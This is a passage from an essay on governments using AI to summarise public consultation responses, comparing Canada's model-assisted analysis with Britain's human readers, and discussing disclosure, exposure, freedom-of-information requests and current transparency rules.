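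Critics also objected to the government's eventual decision. Geist (2026) reports in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the strategy, published in June 2026, contains no plans for AI-specific regulation and that the government intends to rely on updated privacy rules instead. ISED's summary had listed "risk-based regulation" among the public's key themes and reported demands for strict rules on generative AI. Yet ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes the government's mix of openness to AI and candour about the risks as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Because the summary had reported the demand for regulation and ministers chose differently, a better summary would not have satisfied respondents who wanted regulation.

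### Britain's 80 readers

In December 2024, the British government opened a ten-week consultation on whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted books, music and pictures without permission. It preferred to allow this unless the owners opted out. The consultation drew 11,520 responses. The government said in its consultation paper that it would assess responses after the closing date, but it didn't say who or what would read them.

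In May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), one of the departments running the copyright consultation, was promoting its Consult tool as a way to save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year (*Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, 2025). In July, a government spokesperson said that AI might not be used on the copyright responses because officials felt it might not be appropriate (Hersey, *Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright*, 2025). The government eventually committed to having a person read and analyse every response without AI or any other automated tool. The Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials and analysts to the job, according to *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), published by DSIT and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

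That works out at 144 responses per official. If each response took an hour, each official would need about four working weeks to read their share, and one person would need about seven years to read them all. The first results appeared almost ten months after the deadline, which is close to Solomon's estimate for Canada without AI. But the government had apparently not settled on a method by July, so the reading may have been much quicker.

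Human readers also make mistakes and disagree. DSIT and DCMS mentioned consistency checks but gave no error rate or figure for how often readers agreed, so they disclosed even less about accuracy than ISED did. Their statement also did not include the instructions for the 80 readers, which would be the British equivalent of the ISED prompts that Attard-Frost wanted to see.

They did give numbers for the main question, based on the 10,112 people who used the online survey.

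| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless owners opt out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preferred option | 1.5% |

More than 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, used template texts that organisations had supplied. Even if all of these came through the online survey and supported licences, more than 80% of the other online respondents would still have supported licences. The figures do not measure public opinion, because most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries. Most technology companies favoured one of the two exceptions.

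Ministers then backed away from their plan. In January 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it had been a mistake to start with a preferred option (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). In March the government dropped the preference, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry and abroad (UK government, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But it did not adopt the licensing option that 88% had chosen. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

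### Why two cases cannot isolate the reader

The two consultations differed in more than the choice of reader, so researchers can't tell from them whether that choice caused the different reactions.

| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A whole national strategy | Copyright and AI |
| Time to respond | One month | Ten weeks |
| Readers | Four language models, with human review | About 80 officials |
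| Announcement of who would read | After the deadline | After the deadline |
| Figures for the main opinions | None | Published |
| Policy afterwards | No AI-specific regulation planned | Government dropped its preferred option |

The deadline, the missing figures and the policy could each explain why Canada drew more criticism. The policy may be the main reason, since outcomes mattered more than procedures in the Swedish experiments. British creators got at least part of what they wanted, while Canadians who wanted new AI laws did not get them.

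If Britain had used Consult, the software would almost certainly have found the same large majority, and creators would still have welcomed the result. Canada's critics would still have sent their open letter if the government had hired 80 readers, as Britain did, because they wrote it before they knew who or what would read the responses. A different choice of reader might have changed how angry people were, but these cases can't show by how much.

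They also contain very little evidence about ordinary respondents. Nobody appears to have surveyed either group on whether they accepted the process. The known reactions come from professors, journalists, campaigners and politicians, who follow these matters closely and had often taken a side. For example, Complete Music Update's *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception* (2025) focused on the 88% and on a call for ministers to abandon the exception.

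Britain's decision is better evidence of what officials expected than of how respondents would have reacted. A department that was promoting AI for other consultations thought it might be inappropriate for this one. Officials evidently saw a risk, but they could have been wrong.

### When AI is the subject

Their caution made more sense in a consultation on copyright than it would have in one on a new road. Many respondents were writers, musicians and artists who objected to companies feeding their work into AI models, and running their objections through a model could have looked like doing the same thing. Analysing a text is different from training on it, but respondents would have had to trust the government and its suppliers not to train on their responses. ISED did not specify whether it had used any responses for training, as Attard-Frost noted.

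Distrust is common in Canada too. According to BetaKit, an Abacus Data poll found that 61% of Canadians saw AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and social stability, and 52% doubted that federal oversight of AI would keep people safe. But the people most worried about AI are not necessarily the ones who respond to consultations. Among the 1,860 respondents who named their sector to ISED, 35% worked in technology and 15% in arts, entertainment and recreation. In Britain, most respondents were creators. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a consultation about AI will attract mainly sceptics, especially if it announces beforehand that AI will analyse the responses, since the German survey suggests this would discourage some sceptics from responding.

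The suppliers' interests are harder to avoid, because AI companies can gain from the outcome of a consultation on AI policy in a way they can't from one about the route of a road. In Canada, models made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to summarise what people wanted the government to do about such companies. Jonathan Roberge, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, compared asking AI for a report on AI to "a dog chewing its own tail".

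Cohere's position was especially delicate because its model was part of the system that summarised the task force's reports, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, sat in the task force's group on safe AI and public trust. The Canadian government had also given Cohere $240 million towards a data centre and signed an agreement with it on using Canadian technology in government.

Nobody has shown that any of the models favoured its maker. Deliberately training a model to do so would be a large risk for a company. A more plausible worry is that a model might describe hostility to AI in milder terms than respondents used, without anyone intending it. Using models from four rival companies could reduce bias towards any one of them, but would not remove a bias that all the models share. All four companies sell AI and would gain from faster adoption.

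Outsiders could test for such a bias by having several people and the models classify a random sample of answers from ISED's published responses by how favourable each is to AI, then examining where the models and people disagree. Suppose a model departed from the human consensus on 40 answers. If its errors were equally likely to go either way, about 20 would make the respondent seem friendlier to AI than she was, and 30 or more would do so by chance in only about one test in 900. Researchers would need to repeat the test on another subject, because a model might soften complaints of every kind.

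A conflict of interest can reduce perceived legitimacy even if the test finds no bias. People expect a judge who owns shares in a company to step aside from its case, even without proof that the shares affected a ruling. A ministry could run an openly available model on its own computers, which would keep the responses away from the supplier and let others repeat the analysis. But any bias from the model's training would remain, so people should still check a sample of responses before seeing the model's answers.

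ISED had its own interest in the consultation, because it was using the responses to demonstrate a policy while asking people whether they agreed with it. The consultation was partly about whether the government should adopt more AI. ISED presented its AI analysis of the responses as an example of "responsible, Canadian-centred AI adoption", and Solomon argued that the public would want the AI minister to use such tools.

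### How Anthropic and OpenAI have used AI on public input

An AI company that asks the public how its models should behave has an even closer interest, since it runs the consultation, often supplies the software and decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic ran such a consultation in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The winning rules became a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

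Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote on proposed rules. For each rule, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares. With two groups of equal size, a rule with 90% support in one and 30% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A rule with 60% support in both scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ranks higher, although the same number of people support each. The method favours rules that both groups find acceptable and leaves out those that divide them, such as rules about whether to put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

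Anthropic published the votes, so outsiders can repeat this calculation, which they couldn't do with a language model's summary if the prompts were secret. But staff chose which proposals to remove and how to word the principles. Anthropic used the resulting public constitution to train an experimental model, and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude. Participants could see how their votes produced the public constitution, but they had little influence on Claude.

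OpenAI gave a language model a larger role in its 2025 collective alignment project. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, and OpenAI looked for differences between the two sets of rankings. If the model misinterpreted the Model Spec in a way that brought its rankings closer to the participants', the results would have overstated how well OpenAI's rules matched public opinion.

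OpenAI disclosed the method and released the data, so others can look for that error. It also listed the changes it had made to the rulebook and explained why it had rejected others, such as allowing political messages tailored to individuals. ISED's report contained nothing comparable, because the government had not yet decided on its strategy. De Fine Licht and colleagues' experiments suggest that such reasons help people accept a procedure, but OpenAI did not test whether its reasons had that effect on participants.

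Anthropic has also used Claude to interview people. In December 2025 it reported on interviews with 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, which it analysed partly with AI, and in 2026 it published a similar study of about 81,000 Claude users. The AI's role was obvious to participants because they were talking to it. About 97% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7. But people who dislike talking to AI probably declined the invitation, and the 2026 study left out everyone who refuses to use Claude. The satisfaction ratings also don't measure whether participants accept what the company does with their answers.

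An OpenAI-funded experiment came closer to measuring acceptance. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values that should guide ChatGPT's answers to three divisive questions, including one about abortion. Participants then compared values that others had expressed and judged which were wiser. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the result was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

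These figures are encouraging because they include people whose values did not win. But the participants were paid, no company had to follow the result, and no comparison group talked to a human interviewer. Participants also had much more control than people who respond to a typical consultation, because they could each correct the chatbot's summary of their values before anyone else judged it.

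## Silence, discovery and the duty to disclose

Canada's government volunteered a detailed account of its AI analysis and drew criticism that it could have avoided, at least for a while, by keeping quiet. A ministry that saw this might decide not to disclose its own use of AI. Whether silence would protect its legitimacy depends on how likely people are to find out and how they would react if they did.

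### What exposure costs

In Schilke and Reimann's research, people lost more trust in AI users who were exposed by someone else than in those who disclosed their use themselves. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Their participants mostly judged individuals and firms, but a later experiment tested the exposure of a public body.

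Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 Americans four real health messages from the CDC, the main US public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all of them. One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the CDC had not used it. Two groups saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had edited or generated the messages. The last group saw the messages without a label and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for messages like these and decided not to disclose it. The table shows how much participants trusted the CDC afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

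| What participants learned | Trust in the CDC |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI, or that the CDC had not used it | 5.62 |
| The CDC disclosed its AI use on the messages | 5.61 |
| The CDC hid its AI use and the news exposed it | 5.11 |

Exposure lowered trust by about half a point, or just over a third of a standard deviation. Disclosure made no measurable difference, although the margin of error includes a loss of up to 0.17 points. The paper also reports that disclosure in general lowers trust in the source, but that result combines the exposed group with the groups that saw a label. When the groups are separated, nearly all of the loss appears to come from exposure.

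The lack of a penalty for disclosure is surprising given Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments. People's existing opinions of the CDC may have limited the effect of a small badge. The badge did lower the messages' credibility, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Readers also answered fewer questions about the content correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less, but the 17% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a drop of about three percentage points from the average of 79% correct. A ministry that labels its consultation report might similarly keep people's trust but lose some of their confidence in the report.

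The experiment may exaggerate the gap between disclosure and exposure. The exposed group read about the AI just before rating the CDC, whereas the others had seen only a badge among the messages. A more prominent disclosure might have lowered ratings more. No group read a late admission from the CDC, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from journalists finding out first. The basic pattern recurred in a second experiment, on news articles. Based on preliminary results from 997 people, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports that a byline naming AI did not significantly lower credibility, but late disclosure of hidden AI use did.

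### When silence pays

Let S be the legitimacy of a consultation while its AI use stays hidden, D its legitimacy if the ministry discloses the AI, and E its legitimacy if someone else exposes it. Suppose that S is higher than D, and D is higher than E. If *p* is the chance of exposure, silence gives an expected legitimacy of (1 − *p*)S + *p*E, which is the same as S − *p*(S − E). Disclosure gives D for certain. Silence therefore does better on average only if

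*p* < (S − D) / (S − E)

The top of the fraction is how much disclosure lowers the score, and the bottom is how much exposure lowers it. With invented scores of 60 for silence that is never discovered, 50 for disclosure and 40 for exposure, disclosure lowers the score by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Silence therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance of exposure is below 50%.

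The CDC experiment implies a much lower threshold. Disclosure led to a loss of 0.01 points and exposure to a loss of 0.51, so silence would lose fewer points on average only if the chance of exposure were below 2%. That figure could be far off because the loss from disclosure is so uncertain. If it were really 0.17 points, the threshold would be about 33%.

Silence also benefits the ministry less if people suspect that it uses AI. If suspicion lowers S from 60 to 54 and the other scores stay the same, the threshold falls from 50% to 29%. For now, S may not fall much, since Long and colleagues' participants did not suspect AI when the messages didn't mention it.

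*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that people may be suspicious of a claim not to have used AI, so a ministry that has used none may worry about saying so. But the CDC's messages were at least as credible with a denial of AI use as with no mention of AI. A government probably risks little by promising that people will read the responses, as Britain did for its copyright consultation, provided that the promise is true.

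### Repeated use and freedom of information

Ministries usually use such software more than once. Suppose that each consultation carries a 5% chance of exposure, and that after the first exposure people rate all of the ministry's consultations at 40. By the 14th consultation, exposure is more likely than not to have happened. Yet silence gives a higher average score than disclosure until about the 30th, because the ministry will probably have scored 60 on several consultations before anyone found out. A minister who expects to leave office by then could benefit from silence and leave the loss to a successor.

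Freedom-of-information laws, which let people request records from public bodies, make it more likely that the discovery of one undisclosed use of AI will lead to the discovery of the others, because a single request can cover every consultation on which a ministry has used AI. Requests may also be getting easier to make. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Britain's information regulator, notes that many public authorities received more requests in 2025, perhaps because people had begun to use AI to write them.

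Requests can fail, though. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refused to release its data protection assessments of AI for detecting benefit fraud and error, and the regulator upheld the refusal. The requester, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, appealed to a tribunal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*.

A public body also cannot release a record it never made. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to check AI output. Someone who asked the ministry which of its policy documents involved AI might get no useful answer. Because freedom of information requests reveal more about a ministry that keeps careful records, they give a secretive ministry a reason to keep poor ones.

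### Anger at secrecy and anger at errors

Mistakes can also reveal AI use. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of its welfare compliance system, commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited one of the university's law professors with a book the professor had never written. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Rudge alerted the media, and a revised version removed these errors and disclosed that AI had helped to produce the report. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

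The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations knew about some of Deloitte's AI use. Letters in its *Documents released under FOI* (2025) show that it had agreed to let Deloitte analyse computer code with AI. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and complete citations, and it told Australia's finance department that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for the errors without mentioning that AI was the cause.

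When the department asked for its money back, it cited both the flawed report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Public criticism focused more on the errors. Senator Barbara Pocock, who wanted a full refund, accused Deloitte of misusing AI, citing the misquoted judge and the non-existent references. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admits to poor quality and inadequate review but mentions neither AI nor its failure to disclose it. Disclosing the use of AI from the start might have prompted someone to check the citations sooner, but it would not have excused the false ones.

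The revised report may not have cleared up the secrecy either. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte said it had added an account of the agreed work on computer code, but it did not mention adding one of the AI's work on the citations.

Errors like these are easy to spot because anyone can look up a book. A consultation summary that leaves out the nurse's point about strong accents contains nothing visibly false, so readers have no reason to suspect a problem. Better models will also invent fewer references, so discovery may depend more on leaks and records. A ministry's undisclosed use of AI could then go undetected for longer, even if its summaries still left people out.

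In a British case, the reported complaint was about secrecy rather than mistakes. The Independent reported that the DWP was scanning letters from the public to find people who needed urgent help. An internal assessment said that the writers "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative", and welfare experts raised concerns. The department later published an official record of the tool, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, which says it reads about 25,000 documents a day. These letters are closer to consultation responses than Deloitte's report is, because members of the public wrote them and probably expected a person to read them. But someone who needs urgent help may benefit directly from the scan, whereas the nurse benefits only if her comment affects the policy.

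Nobody appears to have measured how either case affected public trust. The CDC experiment is better evidence about the effect of secrecy alone, because trust fell even though nothing was wrong with the messages.

Disclosure can prevent anger at secrecy, but some people will still object to the AI. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation said in its summary of feedback on a proposed law that a language model had classified all 22,821 submissions as for, partly for, against or unclear. Staff studied a sample of 939 for themes and looked at another 605 separately, together about 7% of the submissions. RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025) quotes opposition MP Duncan Webb describing the result as "real people making submissions and computers reading them".

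Nelson City Council, also in New Zealand, used AI differently on 1,505 submissions about its long-term plan. It announced the trial on every submission form, and it says that staff and elected members read every submission. People who disliked the software could therefore take it into account before writing, and still expect a person to read their submission. Webb's objection would have had much less force there, because he accepted AI for help with sorting and wanted politicians to read the submissions.

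### Whether people have a right to know

The calculation with S, D and E measures only perceived legitimacy. A ministry that was certain it would never be caught would still have good reasons to disclose.

People cannot contest what they do not know about. If the nurse knew that software would sort her comment, she could give her point about strong accents its own paragraph, ask which theme the software put it under, or write to her member of parliament as well. If the ministry stays silent, she loses these options without noticing and has no reason to check whether the software sorted her comment correctly.

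Trust that a ministry keeps by concealment is also unwarranted, even if it happens to match the quality of the sorting. A ministry that stays silent because it expects objections relies on people's ignorance of something they would think important. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test, that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it could not survive being made public.

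The ministry wants to save money and avoid criticism, so it is a poor judge of whether the objections are mistaken, though it may be right that they are. If it has evidence that the software works, it can publish it and try to persuade people. The fall from 60 to 50 in the invented example is not simply a drawback of honesty, because the ministry had no right to keep those ten points by hiding the facts.

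This argument allows some secrecy. Britain's health department did not reveal how it detected bots, but it announced that it had removed them and could openly defend keeping the method secret. A ministry that hides its use of AI to sort responses because respondents might dislike it has no comparable reason to give them.

A serious objection to disclosure is that routine tools need no notice. Consultation reports don't mention the spellchecker, or the search function an official used to find a quotation, and people would soon stop reading notices that listed every tool. AI may come to seem just as unremarkable as it becomes part of ordinary office software. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers suggesting that people in science may likewise leave AI use undisclosed because they consider it appropriate or normal. Labels also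 single out software while leaving human shortcuts unmentioned, such as officials reading only one response in ten.

Labels can mislead, too. Altay and Gilardi's readers took a bare label to mean that AI had done everything. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested science texts on 433 people and found that disclosing AI use made accurate texts less credible and misinformation more credible. If the same holds for consultations, a ministry that labels an accurate summary could leave readers worse informed than if it had said nothing.

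The objection is convincing against a notice for every use of AI, but less so against disclosure in a consultation, where a filter or a list of themes can leave a comment out. A better rule would cover any method, human or automated, that affects which comments reach the decision-maker and in what form. It would exempt an official who used AI to polish a sentence, but require a ministry to disclose that its staff had read only one response in ten. The risk that a notice will mislead people is a reason to write a fuller one, since saying nothing also misleads anyone who assumes that officials read everything.

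A rule for everyone would also be fairer to honest ministries. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) warn that the trust penalty encourages concealment and falls on those who comply with disclosure policies. They suggest that the threat of exposure could make people obey a disclosure rule if organisations enforced it strictly, for example with AI detectors. Detectors would be little use for most of what happens in a consultation, because they examine finished text and can't show whether software sorted the comments before an official wrote the report. Enforcing the rule would require ministries to keep records and let someone inspect them.

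### What current rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A ministry's report on a consultation about AI in hospitals would normally fall under this rule if a language model wrote it.

However, the duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A ministry could usually meet both conditions by having an official check the report and publishing it under the ministry's name. The article sets no minimum standard for the review. The duty also does not cover AI that only filters or sorts comments. If an official then writes the report unaided, AI has shaped what the report says without generating any of its text.

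Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a format for publishing information about the tools that public bodies use, including what each tool does and how people oversee it. The government made it mandatory for its departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. It applies to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Software that sorts consultation responses can fall within the second category, and DSIT has published a record for Consult.

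But such a record describes a tool, and the standard does not require a notice on each consultation or summary. The nurse would have to know that the records exist, find the right one and work out whether the tool had processed her comment. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, a press release from the digital rights group Open Rights Group, the MP Victoria Collins argues that government and industry, rather than individuals, should be responsible for finding and challenging harmful systems. A public record helps journalists and campaigners more than it helps the nurse, although she may benefit from what they find.

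Canada's main federal rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and revised in 2025. It requires departments to give notice when automated systems make or help make administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Summarising opinions on a national strategy is not a decision of that kind, so the directive does not cover it. The directive therefore did not require ISED's notice about its AI consultation.

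A separate federal guide on generative AI comes closer to requiring disclosure, because it calls for departments to identify content the tools produce. It could cover a summary written by a model, but it is only guidance, and it less clearly covers a model that just matches comments to themes. None of these rules clearly requires a ministry to tell the nurse, on the consultation form or in the final report, that software sorted her comment.
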